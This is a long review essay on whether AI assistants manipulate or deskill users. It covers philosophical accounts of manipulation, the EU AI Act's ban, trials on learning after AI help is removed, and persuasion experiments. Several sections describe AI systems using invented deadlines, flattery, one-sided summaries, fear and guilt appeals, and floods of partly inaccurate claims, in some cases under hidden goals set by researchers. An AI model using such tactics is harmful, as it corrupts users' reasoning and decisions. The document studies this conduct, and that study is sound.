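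If manipulation requires an intention, and the assistant has none, nobody has manipulated anyone in such a case. Noggle's account requires an intention to lead the person astray. Many other philosophers require at least that the manipulator can act intentionally. In support of this view, Jongepier and Klenk quote Marcia Baron's example that it would be odd to apologise for manipulating someone by saying that you hadn't meant to and hadn't realised you were doing it.

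Baron requires only that a manipulator aim to get her way and be reckless about how she does it. She needn't be aware of that aim. Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, though Joan has never consciously intended that. But Joan has resentments that could explain her behavior. An algorithm that counts clicks has nothing comparable, and it is disputed whether a large language model does.

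The alternative is to look at what the influence does. Mara moves her money at eleven because of a false deadline, and her reasoning goes wrong in the same way whether a manager or an algorithm chose the words. Researchers can also apply this approach without knowing anyone's intentions. However, it is hard to tell manipulation from honest error this way. An assistant that misreads a date might also tell Mara that the fund closes at midnight, with the same effect on her. The best way to tell the two apart is probably to look for a pattern. If the assistant invents deadlines when it has something to sell and almost never otherwise, something in its training or instructions has selected the false deadlines for their effect.

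Some philosophers compromise by saying that technology manipulates in a looser sense, or that its influence is "manipulation-like". This wording is harmless, but it doesn't identify anyone Mara could complain to.

A better answer is that the developer is responsible, and may have manipulated users by not taking enough care over how the system influences them. This fits well with Klenk's account, since a developer can be careless without planning to manipulate anyone. It also puts the responsibility on people who can change the system. But if a developer tests its assistant thoroughly and the assistant still learns to invent deadlines, the developer wasn't careless. On this view there was no manipulation, although Mara is in the same position as before.

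It seems best to separate the two questions. Whether Mara has a complaint depends on what the influence did to her reasoning, and how much blame the developer deserves depends on what it intended or neglected. The same division applies to coercion. If an assistant locked Mara's account without anyone telling it to, she would be just as unable to pay her rent as if someone had ordered it, although almost all theorists, according to Kiener, assume that only people can coerce.

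### Five things an assistant might do

The assistant could tell Mara that her plan to switch is unusually shrewd. It could describe the risky fund's growth but leave out the bad year, or invent the midnight deadline. It could open a form with the risky fund already ticked. Or it could decline to say which fund it would choose until she has worked out what a loss would cost her, so that she learns to judge for herself.

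| | Bypasses or corrupts reason | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence | Carelessness about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Yes, if praise takes the place of a reason | Yes, if the praise is insincere | Very little | Only if she can't easily tell what it is for | Yes, if it is there because users like it |
| One-sided but true summary | Arguably, since she lacks facts she needs | Yes, if the aim is to make growth seem more important than it is | No | Yes, if she couldn't easily discover the omission | Yes, if the developer kept it because it sells |
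| False urgency | Yes | Yes, if someone intended it | Yes | Yes, because she can't easily see that it is false | Yes |
| Default choice | Often, since it relies on inertia | Only if the designer thinks the fund is wrong for her | No, if one tap changes it | Only if she is unlikely to notice the tick or its effect | Usually, since a tick gives no reasons |
| Withholding an answer so that she learns | No | No, if the assistant is open about it | Some, if she needs an answer now | No, if the assistant is open about it | No, since the aim is for her to see the reasons |

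The accounts agree most that false urgency is manipulative, and their only serious reservation is about cases where nobody intended it. They also mostly agree that an assistant that openly withholds an answer is neither manipulative nor coercive. Withholding it could be coercive only if Mara were entitled to the answer, as she might be if she had paid for a service that promised direct advice. Withholding answers may still be a bad idea even when it isn't manipulative or coercive.

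The default is harder to judge. Some defenders of nudges think that arranging options deliberately can't be manipulative, because somebody has to arrange them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with an example. Jones is on a crowded underground train to a job interview and can't help bumping into other passengers. He sees a rival for the job and bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. Similarly, the assistant has to mention one of the funds first, but it still matters why it chose that one. The designer of a form doesn't have even this excuse, because they could leave both boxes empty.

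Whether flattery or the one-sided summary is manipulative depends mostly on facts that the conversation doesn't show, such as why the developer kept that style of reply or what the operator asked for. Two assistants could send Mara the same sentence, and only one might be manipulating her. Someone reading transcripts can find manipulative cues but often needs to know more to establish manipulation.

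On all the accounts, an assistant isn't manipulating Mara if it openly argues for the risky fund because the argument is sound and relevant to her. On all of them, someone can also be manipulated without suffering a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Irving uses a manipulative tactic to keep her from returning. Most people would forgive him, but he has still manipulated her, and it would have been better to find an honest way to help.

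Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will cover every case. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation has several typical features, such as deception and pressure, but that none is necessary or sufficient on its own. Anne Barnhill advises identifying the feature of an influence that people object to and asking whether that feature is a problem. This is a sensible way to judge an assistant, since developers can remove false deadlines without an agreed definition of manipulation.

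### What European law prohibits

Lawmakers do need a definition, or something close to one. If Mara lived in Lisbon, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act would apply to her assistant. Since February 2025, it has prohibited companies from selling or using AI systems that employ subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, under three conditions. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, someone else or a group. A separate clause covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, and it also requires significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's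 worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The words "subliminal", "manipulative" and "deceptive" cover most of what the philosophers describe as bypassing reason, hidden influence and trickery. The law adds a requirement of harm, so Mara would probably have no case over a false deadline that made her money, unless significant harm had been likely from the start. Her case would be much stronger if she had put her whole deposit for a flat into the fund and lost a third of it.

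The European Commission published guidelines on the prohibitions in the same month. They aren't binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over interpretation, but they settle several points in practice. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and its significance depends on factors such as how severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the prohibitions, meaning influence that is open about its aims, gives people accurate and relevant information and leaves them free to choose.

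The guidelines take much the same view of intention as the philosophers who look at effects. The Commission reads the word "purposefully" broadly, so that nobody has to have planned the manipulation. The prohibition also covers a system that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data, or because training on human feedback rewarded them, so a company can't escape it just by saying that nobody told the assistant to invent deadlines.

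An example in the guidelines shows how far the law differs from the philosophical accounts. A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. Quitting may be stressful and uncomfortable, but the Commission doesn't regard this as significant harm, so the prohibition doesn't apply. The chatbot is nonetheless a very clear case of manipulation on the bypassing account.

Article 5 doesn't mention threats, so the company that refused to release Mara's money more likely broke the EU's older consumer law, which bans coercion by traders as an aggressive commercial practice.

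## Whether users understand more after the help is gone

An assistant can be honest with Mara, put no pressure on her and break no law, but still leave her unable to judge the next fund someone offers her. To find out how often this happens, researchers measure unassisted transfer by comparing people whose assistant has been taken away with people who never had one.

Once the assistant was taken away, people who had used it did worse than the comparison group in some of these trials, better in others and about the same in the rest. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how people used the assistant, what the comparison group was doing and how soon the test came.

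### Trials in which people did worse or no better

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published the best-known trial in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. About 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with open access to GPT-4, with a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions, or with no AI. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, report that open access raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. The hints reduced this loss, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions against reading that as a gain over having no AI.

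*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports a milder result from a course on mathematical proof. The researchers randomly assigned 75 of 153 students to get access to an AI system earlier than the rest. While only those students had access, they scored 2.56 points higher on homework than the others. On a midterm exam without AI, they averaged 70.0 and the others averaged 71.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

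*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In the first, 354 Americans worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". After 12 problems, the sidebar disappeared without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

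The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect because people in the AI group could pass its screening test by copying, a problem Liu and colleagues acknowledge. To keep only people who could do basic fractions, they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Together with a simple attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group.

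A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Even if the assistant had no effect on anyone's ability, the AI group would have kept about 44 people who would have failed the test working alone. If those people solved almost none of the last three problems and everyone else did as well as the control group, the AI group's average would have been about 57%.

The second experiment fixed this problem. Its 667 participants first did three easy fraction problems without help, and Liu and colleagues used those to decide whom to exclude. They lost about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. This time the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. The AI group skipped 10% and the control group 7%, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The effect on fractions is therefore probably real, but closer to 6 percentage points than to 17.

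In the third experiment, 201 people answered reading questions like those on the SAT, an American university entrance test. One group had GPT-5 for the first five questions, and neither group had it for the last three. On those three, the AI group answered 76% correctly and the control group 89%. The AI group skipped 8% and the control group 1%. Any answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip, since nobody could have read the passage that quickly.

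### Trials in which people did better

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that ordinary ChatGPT can help. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On a test straight afterwards, without AI, students who had been free to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. (This appears to be the undergraduate study mentioned earlier, with slightly revised figures.)

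A week later, the AI group led by 3.9 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). The AI group also wrote better essays unaided at that point, but this difference fell just short of the threshold too. On the first test, students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules. When Contractor and Reyes left out those who admitted this, the gain on that test fell from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules at the second session.

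Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026), in *StudentBench*, took up Engelbart's idea that better tools could make people better at using and improving those tools. They tested the first step, whether an AI tutor improves people's abilities at all. Their 2,383 participants took a practice test modelled on the GRE, an American graduate school admissions exam. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and took a second test without help. The AI tutors saw each student's mistakes on the first test but not the questions on the second.

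Students with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27. Human tutors did about as well overall, although the study couldn't establish that AI and human tutors were equivalent on verbal questions alone. The AI model behind the cheapest tutor cost seven cents a session to run.

Three smaller pieces of evidence point the same way:

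- *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports trials of a tutor called Medly with pupils studying for GCSE science, which British pupils usually take at 16. The Medly group averaged 13.95 marks on the final test and pupils who revised as usual averaged 11.39. But 31% of the 929 pupils never took that test, and more of them dropped out of the control group (33%) than the Medly group (28%).
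- In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial by Google and the mathematics platform Eedi, 165 British pupils had online tutoring. Those who had support from LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics. Those with human tutors alone solved 60.7%.
- *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* also describes a physics trial by Kestin and colleagues, in which undergraduates learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class.

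Google has an interest in the success of its own model, but the Middlebury researchers had no product to sell. Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other studies and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. That would move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The average mixes tutors with ordinary chatbots, so it is a poor guide to any one product, but it is evidence against the claim that AI generally harms learning.

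### What people used the assistant for

When Liu and colleagues asked the AI group in their second experiment how they had used GPT-5, 61% said mainly to get answers. These people later solved 65% of the problems on their own. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and the 12% who said they hadn't used it solved 89%. Those who had mainly sought answers also skipped the most problems.

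The results of the Middlebury trial also favoured students who asked for explanations. The 9% of AI users who only had the AI do the work handed in essays that graders rated 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's. A week later, when they wrote without AI, their essays were no better than anyone else's, though this group was only a handful of students.

Li and colleagues recorded what people typed during their Othello puzzles. Players who more often explained their own thinking to the assistant did better on later puzzles without its help (a correlation of +0.36), and those who more often asked for the solution did worse (−0.22). One player opened with "[W]here?!" and followed it with "now?" four times, in a conversation that lasted 68 seconds. The player finished that puzzle with 33 of the 64 discs, a narrow win, but averaged 24 in the next two. Another player explained that a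 certain square looked good because it would gain the most pieces. That explanation allowed the assistant to correct the mistake by pointing out that the move would let White take a corner. The player, who hadn't realised that diagonals counted, averaged 36 discs unaided.

Li and colleagues also had 100 people play without AI throughout. In the first puzzle, people with the assistant finished with 27.3 discs on average, compared with 21.5 for those without it. In the later puzzles, the two groups scored almost the same. Only the people who had thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages clearly beat the group without AI, by 1.8 discs a game. People who asked for solutions tended to score better in the assisted puzzle, but players who did well in that puzzle tended to do worse afterwards.

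These are again only correlations. Li and colleagues checked whether people who thought aloud were better players to begin with and found no sign that they were, but their measures of skill barely predicted how well people played later, even among those who never had AI. Liu and colleagues' comparison has a similar weakness, because the pretest on which their groups scored similarly had only three easy problems.

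The same pattern appears among programmers. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) studied developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Contractor and Reyes report that the developers who used AI scored substantially worse on a later test without it. Within the AI group, those who asked the assistant to explain its code did better than those who delegated the work or kept asking it to fix their bugs. Liu and colleagues describe the study's sample as small.

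Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different ways of using the same tool. Contractor and Reyes found six. In four of them, people scored higher on a later test if the researchers had steered them towards working through the material. The gain was 0.18 standard deviations for Bastani and colleagues' hints compared with open access, about 0.13 for pupils who had to take notes, and 0.78 in a trial with a structured sequence of prompts. The other two found no such benefit. A specially built tutor taught students no more than ordinary ChatGPT did, and written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores. How people use an assistant seems to affect what they learn, but most of these experiments compare two ways of using AI, so they can't show that the better way is better than using no AI.

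Exploring evidence with an assistant doesn't guarantee that the skill will last either. In the fact-checking experiment by Churina and colleagues, it worked no better than receiving a verdict. People who received verdicts judged 85% of five claims correctly at first, but only 57.5% of the same claims ten days later. The experiment is a weaker test of withholding verdicts than it seems, because the paper describes the exploring group in one place as getting no verdict and in another as getting one after reviewing the evidence.

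### What the comparison group was doing

In the fraction experiments, the control group spent the session doing fractions by hand and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. People who copied answers missed this good practice, so an assistant that replaces practice will look bad by comparison. The control group in the GRE study watched videos on an unrelated topic, and almost any competent lesson will look good compared with that.

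| Trial | How people could use the AI | What the comparison group did | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, open access | Ask for anything, including solutions | Practised alone | Worse |
| School mathematics, hints | Ask for hints | Practised alone | Smaller loss, no gain shown |
| Fractions and reading | Get the answer on request | Worked alone | Worse |
| Proof course | Ask for help during the course | Got access later | No clear difference |
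| Essay on an unfamiliar subject | As they liked; most asked for explanations | Read and searched for the same length of time | Better, with a smaller lead after a week |
| GRE questions | Take a lesson based on their mistakes | Watched unrelated videos | Better |
| GCSE science | Revise with an AI tutor | Revised as usual | Better, but with uneven drop-out |

Both kinds of comparison are useful. The fraction experiments are the better guide to how much understanding Mara loses by using the assistant if she would otherwise have worked out the two funds' returns on paper, while the GRE study is the better guide if she would have watched television.

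The studies also gave people different reasons to learn. The Middlebury students knew they were supposed to learn the subject, and each correct answer earned them a ticket in a lottery for $100 prizes. People doing fractions earned the same however many they got right, so anyone who just wanted to finish had an incentive to copy.

How long users spend on the work also matters. The Middlebury students had the same 35 minutes with or without AI, and those with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. Outside an experiment, people can stop when the work is done. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, in which AI users did worse in exams mainly if they had been among the fastest to finish their homework. AI users who spent as long on it as students without AI scored the same.

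How much people learn from AI help may also depend on what they already know. In a study by Autor and colleagues that Contractor and Reyes also cite, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to see why a draft was good. If so, less experienced people may learn the least from watching an assistant work.

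### Short sessions and small stakes

The sessions run by Liu and colleagues lasted about 15 minutes, and the test came immediately. An experiment that short can show that copying replaces practice and that people may try less hard just after losing help, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether the effect lasts until the evening or grows over months of daily use. The positive results may not last either. The GRE students sat their second paper straight after an hour of tutoring, and the lead in the Middlebury trial roughly halved within a week.

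The results on persistence are particularly hard to interpret because participants had little at stake. Liu and colleagues told them that wrong answers carried no penalty and that their pay didn't depend on getting problems right. They treat a skipped problem as a sign of reduced motivation, and suggest that instant answers make ordinary effort feel slow. They may be right, but someone who skips a fraction problem when nothing depends on it might still work hard in an exam. Much of ordinary life is like the experiment, though. Nobody will pay Mara to check what an assistant told her about a fund's fees, so a small loss of patience could matter there even if she would try hard in a test.

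Most of these experiments also test whether people fail to learn a skill, rather than whether they lose one they already have. To study loss, researchers need people who were already good at the task. Liu and colleagues cite a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, which reported a risk of deskilling after the doctors had worked with AI. But the study was observational, and Liu and colleagues class it as correlational, so it can't establish that AI was the cause.

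Rismanchian and colleagues used ten years of course records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require the student to manipulate a plot on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% among college students, 31% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school pupils, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds. On a placement test, college students' time on word problems fell in the same way when they were unsupervised, but not when a supervisor was present.

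Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at questions that the system had assigned at random in supervised tests. Over the same period, students' odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. That would lower a 60% success rate to about 53%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain unless students were using AI.

This is the best evidence that the laboratory results also hold in ordinary study, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers couldn't see who used AI, so they inferred it from the kind of problem and whether a supervisor was present. The estimate for supervised tests is also imprecise, since it rests on 6,698 answers and is compatible with a fall in the odds of 2% to 44%.

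### Skills people can afford to lose

Even if assistants weaken some skills, that need not be bad. A navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars can still use GPS. On Engelbart's view, the person and the tool are parts of one system, so a test that takes the tool away measures only part of it. Someone who will always have an assistant may lose little by failing such a test.

The first difficulty is that the help may not always be available. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation from its required training in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy could attack GPS. A navy needs some officers who can use a sextant, but it doesn't follow that everyone with a phone needs to learn how.

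Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, offer a more general way to sort skills. They think it is usually harmless to hand over routine work, such as formatting a document or retrieving a fact, but harmful to hand over reasoning that would have taught the person something. In their example, a graduate student has an AI draft the argument of a review article. She polishes the draft and it reads well, but she can't defend the argument when asked about it. Their theory also implies that handing over the same task can be harmless for one person and harmful for another, since long division is routine for Mara but not for a child who is learning it. The theory's predictions still need to be tested.

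This distinction is useful for teachers, but an adult who only wants good advice may not care whether she learns anything. She does need to know whether she could still tell if the tool had gone wrong. If GPS shows a ship two miles inland, the navigator can usually tell it is wrong by looking out of the window or checking radar and a depth sounder, even if he can't navigate by the stars.

Users often hand over to an assistant the same skill they need to catch its mistakes. Suppose it tells Mara that a fund that has lost a third of its value only has to gain a third to recover. The correct figure is a half, but she will notice the mistake only if she is comfortable with fractions. A calculator won't help unless she knows which calculation to do. Liu and colleagues chose fractions partly because later mathematics depends on them, but people also need them to judge advice like this.

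Mara therefore needs to know enough about investing to recognise an implausible answer, and to notice when one doesn't account for fees or for when she will need the money. She can leave the rest to specialists, as long as some of them can still do the work without the same assistant.

Users also need a way to check the assistant against something else. One Othello player in the study by Li and colleagues questioned the assistant's confidence instead of looking at the board, repeatedly asking whether it was certain and had considered other outcomes. The player went from 41 discs with help to 26 without. Checking against an independent source seems to work better. Gousopoulos (2026), in *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?*, tested an assistant that questioned school pupils about climate policy and left the decision to them. Pupils who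 more often checked its claims against the sources improved more. This is weak evidence because it comes from one group of 90 pupils, and the keener ones may have checked more.

A harder skill for Mara is knowing how much she understands. After playing without help, people who had used the Othello assistant rated their success higher than people who had never had it, although they had hardly played better. The Middlebury students who weren't allowed AI thought it would have added 25.5 percentage points to their score in the second test, but the actual gain was 3.9. Those who had been allowed it guessed 3.0, so experience may correct some of these illusions, at least when a test follows. Mara won't get such quick feedback on her investments, but she could test herself by closing the assistant and trying to explain why she chose 40%.

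Finally, she has to be willing to do the checking, which takes patience with dull problems. That patience is useful for almost every other skill, whereas people can lose the ability to navigate by the stars without losing anything else. GPS is therefore a bad comparison if relying on an assistant wears patience down. It is too early to say that it does, because Liu and colleagues found more skipping in two of their three experiments, and one of those two had the flawed exclusions.

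## Whether assistants manipulate, and whether it works

The midnight deadline in Mara's story is invented. Akbulut and colleagues tested how often their own company's model, Gemini 3 Pro, uses such tactics and whether they work.

### Nine studies with a hidden goal

They ran nine studies, one each on policy, finance and health in the UK (3,590 people), the US (3,749) and India (2,762). Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they might be asked whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. In the finance studies, the choice was between two funds, and Mara's is based on it. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves some people groggy the next morning, and a slower one with few side effects.

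The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The control group turned over cards that favoured one side. The other two groups chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges, and the researchers gave the model a hidden goal of winning the person over to one side. They also told it to use manipulative cues with one of these groups, and not to invent information or deceive anyone in the other.

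Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. They could sign a petition, ask to see an adviser, or give up part of a bonus to support a campaign, back their investment or try a supplement. At the end, the researchers told them that the campaigns, funds and supplements didn't exist.

People who started on the opposite side counted as persuaded if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who started neutral or already leaned the intended way counted if they moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. The percentages below are based on Akbulut and colleagues' published counts, combined across the three countries.

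| | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI with a hidden goal, told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: moved further the same way | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: moved further the same way | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: staked bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
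| Health: moved further the same way | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effect in finance, where the effects on beliefs and money were clearly larger in both AI groups than with the cards. In policy, it changed more beliefs than the cards did and got more people to sign a petition (39% and 40% in the AI groups, compared with 34% with the cards), but the difference in donations could be due to chance.

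In health, talking to the model made people no more willing to pay for a supplement or see an adviser. The model instructed to use cues did get more people to switch supplements than the cards did. Without those instructions, the odds of a stronger preference were about a quarter lower after a chat than after reading the cards (odds ratio 0.73).

Akbulut and colleagues suggest two explanations. Gemini's safety training on medical topics may have kept it close to its script, and participants did rate it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable in health than in the other subjects. The health cards may also have been unusually convincing, because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements. A test of persuasion in one subject is therefore a poor guide to persuasion in another. Results from one country are also a poor guide to another, since the Indian results differed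 significantly from the British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons.

### Three times as many tactics

Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to look for the eight tactics in Gemini's replies, but only in the policy conversations, because they had checked that model's judgement only on policy. Gemini used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when given only the hidden goal. The most common were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on another group of people. An assistant can do all of these without stating a falsehood, which may be why an instruction not to deceive didn't eliminate them.

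Gemini used cues more than three times as often in the first group as in the second. But 49% of people switched sides in the first group and 46% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is the main evidence that how often an assistant uses cues doesn't reliably predict how many minds it changes. If a company removed every cue from its assistant, the assistant might still change just as many minds.

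Some tactics may even backfire. People were less likely to accept the model's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to accept it where it attacked another group or cast doubt on what others had told them. These correlations are weak, and Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct for how many they tested. The causation could also run the other way, since a model might appeal to guilt only after its arguments had failed.

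The health results complicate this, because 55% of people switched when the assistant was instructed to use cues, compared with 41% when it wasn't. Nobody counted the cues in those conversations. The version without that instruction was also told not to invent anything, so the gap might reflect the freedom to make things up rather than the use of guilt and fear.

The counts are also uncertain. The second model agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but it agreed with ordinary people on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult cases. Few people would dispute that an invented deadline is manipulative, but it is harder to say when a warning about a real danger becomes an appeal to fear.

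### Ordinary use and honest persuasion

Both AI groups talked to a model with a hidden goal, so neither group's results show what happens in ordinary use. The 8.8% figure is therefore not the rate at which Gemini manipulates people who ask it for help. Mara's assistant would resemble that model only if someone had secretly told it to sell her a fund.

Akbulut and colleagues report one figure for a model without such a goal, from simulated conversations in which a language model played the participant. When they told Gemini only to help this participant reach a decision, 1.9% of its replies contained a cue. The figure was 22.3% when Gemini had a hidden goal and 64.5% when it was told to use cues. These last two rates are more than twice those in conversations with real people, so 1.9% may also be too high. The second model may also have wrongly flagged some of those replies, because it can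 be hard to tell casting doubt on a source from sensible advice to check it.

The efficacy figures also include honest persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details better than cards could. If so, part of the model's success in finance came from teaching people well, though it did so to serve a hidden goal.

The conversations could still have been manipulative. Participants rated their agreement with the statement that the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. In finance, the average was 3.8 out of 5 in both AI groups, although the chatbot's actual priority was to promote one fund. Anyone who thinks a sound argument can manipulate people if its purpose is hidden could object to all of these conversations, including those without any cues.

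### Persuasion by volume

Larger experiments on political opinions give a better idea of what does change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 issues. On average, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, and 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

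The researchers assigned the models different strategies at random. Providing plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to a person's moral values, or drawing out their own experiences as some canvassers do, worked less well than that simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to what the model knew about the person added less than half a point on average.

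More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Fact-checking software rated 81% of all the models' claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to use a lot of information and 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points, with about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

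The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But the rest of the data also suggest that models became less accurate because they made more claims.

Several of the same researchers also compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which positions they wanted to argue and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. They then chatted by text with members of the public, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person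 or an AI.

The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI models beat them by 4.6 points. The models beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points and random online workers by 8.2. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their results improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

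The AI no longer did better than the coached debaters when the researchers made it write about as little and as slowly as a debater. Ordinarily its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. With these limits, the number of factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims correlated closely with how much opinions changed, whether or not the claims were true.

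If a conversation with 37 claims lasted the typical 14 minutes, the AI made a new claim about every 23 seconds. Participants didn't seem to notice when it was wrong. How strongly they felt that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

The conspiracy experiments suggested that people take most of an assistant's facts on trust. Here they also seem to have been swayed by the sheer number of facts. The researchers can't rule out that a particular point persuaded them instead, since someone who hears 37 points is more likely to hear one that matters to them.

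It is also debatable whether this was manipulation. The AI didn't threaten anyone or play on guilt, and some of the models were more accurate than the people they beat. But on Klenk's account, whether a reply is manipulative depends on why it was chosen. In part of the 2025 research, a second model predicted how far each of at least 12 possible replies would shift the person's opinion, and the assistant sent the one with the highest score. Klenk's account would class this as manipulation even if every word of the reply was true, because the reply wasn't chosen to help the person see the reasons.

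When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation may matter little in the long run, unless it comes just before a vote or a purchase. Nobody has yet tested what happens to people who talk to the same persuasive assistant every day.

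### From opinions to actions

The opinions people report on a scale are also a doubtful guide to what they will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

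The AI versions that changed the most opinions did not collect the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the worst of eight strategies for getting them to sign, adding 16.2 points. Getting people to plan how they would act added 21.2 points, and building up from small commitments added 20.6. A model that could mix all the strategies, including appeals to emotion and to the regret people might feel later, added 23.7.

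Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. This suggests that an assistant could influence someone like Mara in a way that a before-and-after test of opinion would miss. If she already leaned towards the risky fund, the assistant could get her to move her money tonight without changing her opinion of it.

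AI also raised more money than professional canvassers in the 2026 experiments against human experts. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6p, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3p. The canvassers were at some disadvantage because they had to work by text with strangers, and the experiment involved only small sums. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

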